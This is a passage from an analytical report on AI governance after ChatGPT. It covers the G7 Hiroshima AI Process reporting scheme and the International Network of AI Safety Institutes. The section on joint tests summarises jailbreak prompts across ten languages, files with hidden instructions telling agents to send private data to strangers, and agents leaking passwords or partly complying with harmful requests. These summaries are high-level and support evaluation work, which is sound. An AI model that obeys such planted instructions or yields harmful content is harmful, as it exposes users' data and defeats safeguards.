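The process has kept going because each presidency could leave most of the work to the OECD, which has a permanent staff. Canada's presidency in 2025 seems to have added the least, but the first round of reporting still went ahead. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by an American nonprofit, lists a leaders' statement that June and a ministerial declaration that December.

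France did more. At a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris on 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which has separate questions for companies that build models, build applications on them or only use them. The OECD particularly wanted to attract small and medium-sized firms. Including them should make the scheme more durable, because it will depend less on a few large companies. It also moves the scheme some way from its original purpose of monitoring the developers of the most advanced systems.

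Japan has gathered a wider group of supporters, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. More than 49 countries and regions had joined when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it in May 2024, as reported in Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By March 2026 it had 66 members, and 38 companies and other organisations had joined an associated partners' community, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

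The group is far broader than the G7, and its membership is still rising more than three years after the Hiroshima summit. But joining requires very little of a government. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries that "support the spirit" of the process, and its action plan for 2026 lists voluntary activities. Bogen and colleagues also noted in January 2026 that organisations from 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, could not use the reporting scheme because their governments met none of the OECD's conditions.

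### Do the reports contain anything new?

Ema and colleagues asked the people who had written the reports this question more or less directly. Some had mainly reorganised information that was already public. Others had to collect new data inside the company and write new documents, and several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved. The interviewees spoke anonymously, and the paper doesn't give the size of each group.

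Much of the material in the reports seems to have been old, at least from the largest developers. Microsoft's first report ran to 60 pages and Anthropic's to 10, and about a third of the first 24 relied heavily on links to other documents. Some companies used links to add detail, while others used them instead of answering. Bogen and colleagues found it paradoxical that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have said the most, sometimes gave less detail and pointed to policies they had already published. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Many described red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but few gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked.

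(Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of its authors has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. If this had any influence, it would more likely have softened the criticism.)

The vagueness came partly from the questions, and version 2.0 partly fixes this. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) welcome its more structured questions, including some on systemic risks and on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But they point out that the OECD still does not ask an organisation which risks it faces, or which of its safeguards addresses which risk. A company could therefore complete the questionnaire without naming any risk from its own products.

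They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including any Hiroshima reports they found, for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment with human goals. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed on a stock exchange, but the open invitation to report has not led most of the listed developers to discuss misalignment, one of the risks that worried governments at Bletchley.

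### A common vocabulary, or a record of existing practice

The case for the process is that it gives governments and companies in many countries one list of topics to work from. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the code as a common framework that fits closely with G7 members' existing policies, which should make those policies easier to connect. A company that operates in several countries could then describe its practices once. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the scheme a "quiet but significant revolution" and cites participants who said that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

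Comparing the answers can also reveal patterns that no single report would show. The OECD found in the first 20 reports that most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but that watermarks and other technical methods of marking AI-generated content were still mostly at the trial stage in larger firms. Marking such content is one of the code's 11 actions, so the reports showed that practice lagged behind the code on this point.

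Ema and colleagues noticed, however, that companies do not yet fully share a vocabulary and use words such as "safety" and "transparency" in different senses. The reports are also hard to compare because, in the first round, 13 organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Participants strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. They may be right, but without some comparison a careful company gains little advantage over a careless one that writes a good report.

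The evidence better fits the sceptical view that the scheme records what companies already do. The scheme's supporters give advice close to this view. The *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide for organisations preparing a report, includes a worksheet to fill in from existing materials and recommends honesty about current practice over "perfect compliance". Where companies have changed their practices, binding law may have influenced them more than the scheme did. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found an emphasis on EU legislation in the OECD's analysis of the first reports. None of these studies identifies a model that a company delayed or a safeguard it added because of the Hiroshima code.

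A record of existing practice can still be useful if governments later build on it. Saeri and colleagues compare the scheme with climate reporting, where companies first disclosed what they liked, then followed a common voluntary framework, and finally came under legal duties based on it. They cite research finding that listed companies in Britain cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government required them to publish the figures. The Hiroshima scheme, however, is still voluntary in its second version.

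## Was ChatGPT the cause, or only the occasion?

ChatGPT probably determined when the new institutions appeared, but had much less influence on what they became. Many of the ideas behind them were several years old by November 2022, and Britain turned its attention to extreme risks after other events in spring 2023.

If ChatGPT caused the institutions to be founded, it did so in three steps. The release drew attention to AI, the attention changed what officials believed or felt they had to do, and officials then made decisions they would not otherwise have made. The evidence is good for the first step and weaker after that.

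### Attention

News coverage of AI rose quickly after ChatGPT's release. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after it. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842, a little more than sixfold (their abstract says tenfold). On most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT by name.

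The share of articles with some language of danger or risk also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. The number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380, mostly because there was much more coverage of every kind. Two annotators then read 400 of the sentences about danger and judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from references to specific misuse such as fraud, though vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

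Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused these changes. Their second period ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes the release of GPT-4 and both of that spring's open letters. Coverage began to climb around ChatGPT's release, but a six-month average can't show how much of the worry came later. They also left out paywalled newspapers, which officials may be more likely to read, and they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

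*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months, before GPT-4 and the letters. People in technical jobs such as programming tended to join the discussion early and to be positive. People who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion became more critical mainly because sceptics arrived, while the early enthusiasts largely kept their views. This suggests that the early attention came more from curiosity than from fear.

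Politicians do not seem to have led the debate, at least in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. The number grew much faster from January 2023, especially for pieces on near-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians wrote 14. Nine of the politicians' pieces made no argument about risk, and none discussed long-term or existential risk. This is a small sample from one country, but it fits the British case, where researchers and company heads warned about AI before ministers did.

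### What officials believed

The clearest before-and-after evidence on officials comes from American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The overall increase was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for party, education and other differences.

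The officials' expectations of AI changed much less. The survey asked how AI would affect such things as jobs, surveillance and democracy between 2025 and 2050, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two survey years on any of them. Support for specific policies, such as checking hiring software for bias, didn't change significantly either. The one apparent exception was a general question about AI's impact up to 2100, on which negative views rose from 35% to 55%, but the researchers also used that question in an experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Overall, the officials seem to have become more convinced that government should act, but not to have changed their minds much about what AI would do.

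The two surveys reached different people, so they can't show that any individual changed their mind. The second also followed GPT-4 and the pause letter, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. More seriously for this question, the respondents were township officials, who don't found international institutions. Most did not even expect their own local government to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

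The evidence about national governments comes mainly from documents, and Britain's show a large change. In 2018 the House of Lords committee that proposed a London summit thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Ritchie and colleagues recount that in July 2022 the government was still asking regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Sixteen months later the government hosted a summit about risks that were still largely hypothetical.

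Cheung attributes this change to a sense of crisis and treats the ability to set the agenda in this way as a form of power. Cheung traces the concern to several prominent models released in late 2022 and early 2023, not to ChatGPT alone.

The EU reacted to the same releases with different concerns. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied EU policy documents and media articles from the period of ChatGPT's rise and the EU's AI Act. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education, and what happens when risks occur at scale. Human extinction is not among its main findings. Governments therefore had some freedom in how they interpreted ChatGPT, and the release alone cannot explain why Britain made extreme risk its theme.

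Even where officials wanted to act, attention led to proposals more often than to laws. By Hatz and colleagues' count, members of the US Congress introduced 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law.

### The work already under way

One rival explanation is that governments were building AI institutions anyway. By November 2022 they had done a good deal:

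- June 2018: The European Commission sets up an expert group on AI.
- May 2019: The OECD adopts its principles on AI, which Britain helped to draft.
- June 2020: Fifteen founding members, including Canada, France and the EU, launch the Global Partnership on AI to bring governments and experts together.
- April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- September 2021: Britain publishes a national AI strategy, which briefly proposes future work on catastrophic risks.
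- October 2022: The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced computing chips.

In Washington, most of this earlier interest was in economic growth and competition with other countries. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. The events and statistics cited in them to justify action were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and very few concerned social or ethical harm. Statements about ethics were common but often led to no specific policy. The US government had taken AI seriously without an accident, but its interest led more naturally to research funding and technical education than to safety testing.

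The AI Act best shows what ChatGPT changed, because the Commission's draft was already public when OpenAI released the chatbot. That draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, which it sorted by risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. In June 2023 the European Parliament added requirements for general-purpose systems. Negotiators later added a category for models with systemic risk, initially defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold at the time.

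*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) describes this as a general pattern, with the release turning policymakers' attention to general-purpose AI after years of concern mainly with deepfakes and control of information. The paper dates ChatGPT's launch a year too late, and its account of the earlier period omits most of what the AI Act proposal covered. But its main point fits the Act's history. The EU would have passed a law on AI in any case, and ChatGPT led it to add rules on general-purpose AI.

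Earlier work explains the AI safety institutes less well. None of the bodies founded before 2022 had the job of testing frontier models, and no government had seriously proposed giving them that job.

### Advocates and companies

Another explanation is that a small group of people had spent years preparing for this moment. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, holds a hostile version of this view. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks claims that money from Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks and gaining the benefits. The polling is weak evidence for Sacks's claim, since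 China and the United States differ in many ways unrelated to Open Philanthropy.

The evidence of the advocates' influence is better in Britain. *Outside the system* (2023), a critical Byline Times article about their place in Sunak's taskforce, reports that Paul Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had also advised Open Philanthropy in 2017. That year the funder gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, became one of the government's technical partners for the summit. Even the standard history of these events comes from people with a stake in them. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote it, was also the lead author of a 2023 paper on regulating "frontier AI", a term that Britain soon put in the taskforce's name.

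These links help to explain why Britain had experts and proposals ready, but they don't explain the timing. In 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI more capable than people, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. Governments founded no institute in response for the next eight years. ChatGPT did a lot to give the advocates the audience they needed.

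Companies are harder to treat as a separate cause, because they made the systems that governments were reacting to. Khanal and colleagues think ChatGPT's launch strengthened these companies. They add a fourth stream, technology, to Kingdon's framework, with the companies as its main actors. Their paper *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) describes companies that can influence which problems governments notice, which solutions they consider and whether the politics are favourable. In a National University of Singapore feature, the researchers say they found fewer clashes between companies and governments than they had expected, and connect this with the growing popularity of generative AI.

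Hall and Ray, researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, saw this influence at Bletchley. They wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) that discussion since ChatGPT had "shifted sharply toward existential or catastrophic risk", partly because of American technology companies. They feared this focus would draw attention away from problems such as election disinformation, but also thought no rules would work without the companies' support. The news study found a related change, with executives and political leaders appearing in a larger share of coverage after the release.

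But *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence as having grown over the past decade, so that influence alone cannot explain why governments acted in 2023. If ChatGPT's release gave company heads a hearing with prime ministers, then lobbying was one way the release led governments to act. Lobbying may have affected the new institutes' powers more than whether they were founded, since companies had good reason to prefer voluntary testing to legal duties.

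### National ambition

Sunak also wanted a bigger role for Britain. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, credited him with attempting global leadership on a subject that mattered to the country in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written a week before Bletchley. Less generous observers in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describe the summit as an attempt to regain influence after Brexit, led by an unpopular prime minister with an election approaching.

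In the same article, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak chose existential risk as the summit's subject to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. The choice was therefore partly a matter of diplomatic convenience. The G7 had already taken up generative AI as people were using it, which left the more extreme risks for Britain.

Prestige may also have helped the series continue. *AI Safety* (2024) suggests that South Korea and France offered to host the next summits because they did not want to be left behind, although this is a guess about motives. Britain had already declared in 2021 that it wanted to be "a global AI superpower", but for two years that ambition led mainly to plans for growth. It helps to explain why Britain in particular took the lead once there was an international effort to lead.

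### GPT-4 and the open letters

The most convincing rival explanation, at least for Bletchley, is that GPT-4 and the two open letters caused much of what people credit to ChatGPT. Britain's white paper still put growth first four months after ChatGPT's release. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told ITPro Today that until the pause letter of March 2023 "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain. The dates support him, though as an EU legislator he had some interest in making Britain look slow.

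Many of the people behind the letters had already held similar views for years, and ChatGPT had made those views newsworthy. Some of the argument had also begun before GPT-4 or either letter. Bruinsma and colleagues describe an opinion piece in a Swedish newspaper from 18 February 2023, whose author already considered ChatGPT a small step from artificial general intelligence and accused the leading companies of playing Russian roulette. The letters also don't explain the Hiroshima Process well, since G7 leaders began it before the extinction statement appeared and were concerned with more everyday matters.

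OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI or a competitor would probably still have released a very capable chatbot within a few months. The founding of the institutions depended on some system of this kind reaching ordinary users, and ChatGPT happened to be the first.

### A feared catastrophe in place of a real one

A reader could accept all this and still deny that the institutions formed without a disaster, on the grounds that leaders were responding to a catastrophe they expected in the future. Some of them said so. Quartz reported that Sunak organised the summit to improve understanding of AI that some scientists warned could threaten humanity's existence. In a September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement and called for "a new global framework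 for AI", according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023).

Past disasters helped make the prediction believable. The extinction statement compared the risk from AI to pandemics, and its readers had just lived through one. Chatham House researchers argue that how people frame an incident determines whether they see it as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that calls for an exceptional response. By that reasoning, the scientists who signed the letters turned a product launch into something like a crisis.

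This describes Bletchley well, but it fits the G7's work and the American measures less well. ITPro Today reported at the time that the White House was concentrating on bias, lost jobs and national security. These concerns shaped Biden's executive order.

The claim that institutions need a disaster is almost impossible to disprove if a feared disaster counts as one, because nearly every safety body exists to prevent something people fear. Read that way, the claim also gives no reason to expect governments to wait until harm occurs. It is interesting only if it means that fear is not enough and people must first see the harm, and the events of 2023 are a counterexample to that version.

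The objection still matters, because a predicted catastrophe affects politics differently from a real one. There are no victims and no failed part to replace, and opponents can say that the prediction will never come true. Sunak himself described losing control of AI as an extreme and unlikely possibility. When leaders take such a risk seriously but disagree about how likely it is, the obvious step is to learn more about it. The institutes and the international scientific report were both ways of doing that.

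Hall and Ray suggested that 27 countries might unite more easily around vague, long-term risks than around present harms, which they quarrel over. If Hall and Ray are right, fear of a catastrophe makes it easier to found an institution but harder to give it power over anyone. In that case, a summit like Bletchley may have required both the release of a surprising new system and public warnings from well-known scientists and company heads that the technology might kill everyone.

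### What would have existed anyway

The last column of this table contains estimates, because nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT. The estimates assume that no comparable chatbot would have reached the public for several more years.

| Institution | What existed by November 2022 | Probable result without such a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | OECD principles and earlier G7 work on AI | Some G7 work on AI, but no code for developers in 2023 |
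| British AI Safety Institute | Proposals for a national programme on language models | A programme to support industry, with a safety institute much later or never |
| American AI Safety Institute | Work on AI risk at the US standards agency | More guidance, but probably no separate institute |
| AI summits | The Lords committee's proposal of 2018 | Later, and probably about ethics or growth |
| International scientific report | The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a plan for an expert panel | Later, perhaps through the OECD or the UN |
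| The Network | No comparable group of testing bodies | Very unlikely, with few or no institutes to connect |
| Council of Europe convention | A committee preparing a treaty | Almost certainly, in similar form |
| Global Digital Compact | A UN proposal of 2021 | Very likely, with less about AI |

ChatGPT seems to have influenced the G7's Hiroshima Process. Japan was due to chair the G7 in 2023 anyway, and AI would probably have been on the agenda. But *Governance fix* (Ulnicane, 2025) counts the process among the first international initiatives specifically about generative AI, along with OECD reports and the Bletchley summit. Leaders would probably not have singled out generative AI that May if hardly anyone had been using it.

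More things had to happen for the British institute to exist, because it grew out of a taskforce that ministers had meant for industry. Without ChatGPT's release, ministers might still have set up a taskforce, but it would probably have been less prominent, and its staff would have worked on computing power and public services. The American institute and the Network both depended partly on Britain's decision to create its institute, so their link to ChatGPT is less direct, but they would probably not exist without it.

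For some of the other institutions, the release may only have brought forward a founding that would have happened within a few years anyway. Even so, the timing mattered, because companies were training much larger models every year, and an institute that opened in 2026 would have missed the chance to test several generations of them.

The claim that ChatGPT triggered international institutions is about half right. The institutes, the Network and the Bletchley summit, none of which can compel a company to do anything, probably would not have appeared when they did without a public chatbot like ChatGPT. But Britain also needed prepared advocates, an ambitious prime minister and the warnings of spring 2023. The release made much less difference to the measures with legal force. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, and the Council of Europe had begun work on its convention, before ChatGPT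 was released.

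## What has the network of AI safety institutes done, and how has it changed?

The Network has helped governments understand why they can test the same AI model and get different results. It does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Companies give their new models to individual governments, mainly the British and the American, under separate agreements. Both governments have tested many more models since 2024, although they have removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

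### What an institute does

Britain, the United States and Japan set up the first institutes, Japan in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) finds that all three have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no power to regulate it. They mainly evaluate AI models by testing what the models can do and how they behave on tasks related to dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institutes also research AI safety, help write standards, and bring together governments, companies and scientists.

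An evaluation usually combines several methods. *Our First Year*, by the British institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes how the institute's evaluations work. Automated benchmarks test a model with hundreds of questions to measure its abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat then probe the model in realistic scenarios. The institute also runs studies similar to randomised trials, in which novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task using AI, and researchers measure how much it helped them.

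The British institute tested 16 models in its first year. Ilott and Leung write that the results are not "government safety certificates", and that the institute cannot publish all of them because they often contain sensitive material. If its staff find a dangerous ability, they can tell the company and ministers, but they cannot stop the model's release. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. Outsiders therefore had little evidence that companies had changed their conduct, which is the most important sign that the institute's work has substance.

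The members of the Network differ a great deal in money and mandate. Araujo and colleagues listed seven of them in October 2024:

| Member | Main work | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tests, research, international coordination | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | Tests, standards | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Japan | Tests, standards | Unclear |
| EU | Regulation, codes of practice, tests | €46.5 million to set up |
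| Canada | Tests | C$50 million |
| Singapore | Research | $37 million to set up in 2022 |
| France | Research, innovation, tests | Unclear |

The British figure may be too low, because it matches the British taskforce's original budget, while Camrose had given the Lords a figure of about £65 million a year. Even using the lower figure, TIME put Britain's budget at around ten times the American one. The American institute had about a dozen staff in late 2024, and TIME reported that its offices were moldy.

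The EU's member, the AI Office, is an exception to the institute model because it regulates AI across the EU under the AI Act. It can therefore use what it learns from testing to enforce legal duties. Singapore gave the role of institute to an existing research centre. France's evaluation centre puts more emphasis on innovation.

Critics of the first institutes thought their mandate was too narrow. Some wanted more work on national competitiveness, and others wanted more on fairness and bias. Araujo and colleagues also report concerns that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and that their closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. The British and American governments later moved their institutes towards security and competitiveness, and away from bias.

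### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU endorsed on 21 May 2024. The statement expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed steps that this might involve, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. It did not commit them to any particular step.

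Six months later the US Commerce and State departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which became the first chair. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were only potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya, the only African member, joined without having signed the statement.

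In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four priorities:

- **Research:** study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** work towards common methods, perhaps through joint exercises.
- **Guidance:** develop shared ways of interpreting test results.
- **Inclusion:** share information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

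The members qualified each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They described the Network as a forum for technical expertise and did not mention a secretariat or a common budget.

NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International ...* lists more than $11 million pledged at the launch by governments and private funders for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio or video. The United States offered $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The Knight Foundation, an American charity, promised $3 million, and two other private funders gave smaller sums. The pledges total $11 million only if the Korean and Australian money is counted for a single year, so the full commitment was larger. Each funder paid for its own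 programme, and the Network itself got no budget from these pledges.

The members also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and involve many kinds of participants. These criteria cover how to assess risk, but members left open how much risk would be too much. In the week before the meeting, Ilott and Leung had hoped governments would go further and agree in advance on which harms to look for and how to detect them, so that they could respond quickly if the risks grew. The Network has since worked mostly on detection.

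### China's absence

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it did not join the Network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the summit's voluntary commitments for developers. But China did not sign the statement on a network of institutes and was "conspicuously absent" from the list of members in San Francisco.

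At the time, China had no obvious counterpart to send. Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI Safety Network with little government involvement and almost no published information about its work. Chinese institutions later formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. The presence of leading Chinese AI figures at Bletchley and among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China.

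Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* warns against calling CnAISDA China's AI safety institute. CnAISDA includes nearly all of the country's top AI research institutions, but it is a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. The Chinese government may not yet have decided what it wanted, or may have preferred to keep the existing arrangement. The international Network therefore includes many of the governments that want to test advanced AI, but not China, one of the two leading AI powers.

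### The joint tests

The Network ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025, mainly to learn how governments could test models together. The results for particular models mattered less.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
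| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests | 10 | Nine members |
| July 2025 | Several, unnamed | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents | 9 in the fraud and leak tests | Nine members |

The dates for the second and third exercises are those the British institute gives or the month in which the Network published its results. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not among the nine participants in either of the others. (Singapore's institute later wrote of nine other members taking part in the third, one more than its report names.)

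#### The same model, different scores

For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested a model that Meta had already released to the public. They deliberately used well-known and rather easy tests, but they report in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that their scores still differed.

Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore first recorded 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to pick out the final number. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

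The reading test raised a harder problem, because the difference in scores did not come from a mistake. On a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy, the United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions to the model and asked it to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. Both approaches are defensible, because careful instructions help show what a model can do at its best and simple ones may better show what an ordinary user will get.

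If a score can vary by nine points on an easy reading test, two governments could test for a dangerous ability and reach opposite conclusions without either making an error. The three institutes therefore discussed agreeing on methods before a test begins, and reporting a range of results instead of a single figure.

#### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated them into languages that included Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts through both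 models. A third model graded the answers, and then people who spoke the language did too.

The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though results for every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In several languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues concluded that people still need to check the grading model's output, especially for mixed answers like these.

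They also found that an accurately translated prompt can still test something slightly different from the original, for example if it keeps an English name and so mixes two languages. Most results came from a single run in each language, and few people checked the grades, so the small gaps between languages are only indicative. The main achievement was finding suitable native speakers for all ten languages, which no single institute could easily have done.

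#### Agents with tools

The third exercise tested AI agents. An agent with access to email or a bank account could carry out a fraud, while a chatbot can only give the fraudster advice. Singapore and its partners gave the agents simulated tools, so that no real harm could result, and recorded each step the agents took (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

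The agents did poorly. In the British AI Security Institute's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, the pass rate in English was about 40%. The better agent reached about 57% in its best language, compared with top scores of about 99% on some parts of the earlier chatbot exercise. Two other models graded the tasks and disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of them. The models were more lenient than the human graders in most languages.

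These figures exaggerate the danger somewhat. Under the scoring rules that Seah and colleagues describe, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work out how to use its tools, so a 40% pass rate doesn't mean that agents caused harm 60% of the time. The models and tasks also differed from those in the earlier exercise, so the fall in scores alone doesn't show that agents are less safe than chatbots.

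Britain led a separate set of hacking tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They gave two openly available models public hacking exercises and varied the conditions. Doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), brought almost no additional successes. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some of those failures may have been due to the test rather than the model.

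The finding about text limits may not hold for stronger models, as the British institute noted at the time. In July 2026 it warned that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The differences in members' budgets are therefore a scientific problem as well as a political one, because an institute with little computing power may report a lower risk than a richer one for the same model, even if both follow the same method.

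The exercises gave governments practice in working together and exposed errors that each might have missed alone. The public can learn little from them about particular products, since the second and third reports do not link their results to named models. The first two exercises also used models whose weights were already public, so the institutes could not have influenced the decision to release them.

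Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a smaller follow-up to the third exercise that used more realistic tasks. The follow-up focused on how agents leak data during routine work when nobody is trying to misuse them.

### Written guidance

At first the Network's guidance consisted mainly of lessons in its test reports. In July 2025 the institutes that ran the hacking tests recommended that testers try a few settings on a small number of tasks before starting a full evaluation. They also recommended setting the text limit high enough that raising it further makes little difference, and checking that an agent could have completed every task it failed.

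The Network finished its first separate guide a year later. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as advice for independent organisations that test AI models. The guide covers how to choose a test that suits the question, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep records that help find errors. These topics closely match the problems in the first joint exercise. The guide also builds on NIST AI 800-2, published by the American standards agency, so American work has influenced the Network's methods even though the United States was absent from two of its tests.

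Individual institutes have published on questions the Network raised in a February 2026 blog post. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details that could help someone make a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's institute advised testers with limited resources to decide first which results would change somebody's decision. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete product instead of only the model inside it.

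The guide is voluntary, so its value depends on whether testing organisations adopt it. The Network completed it only in July 2026.

### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He said in the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The announcement also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

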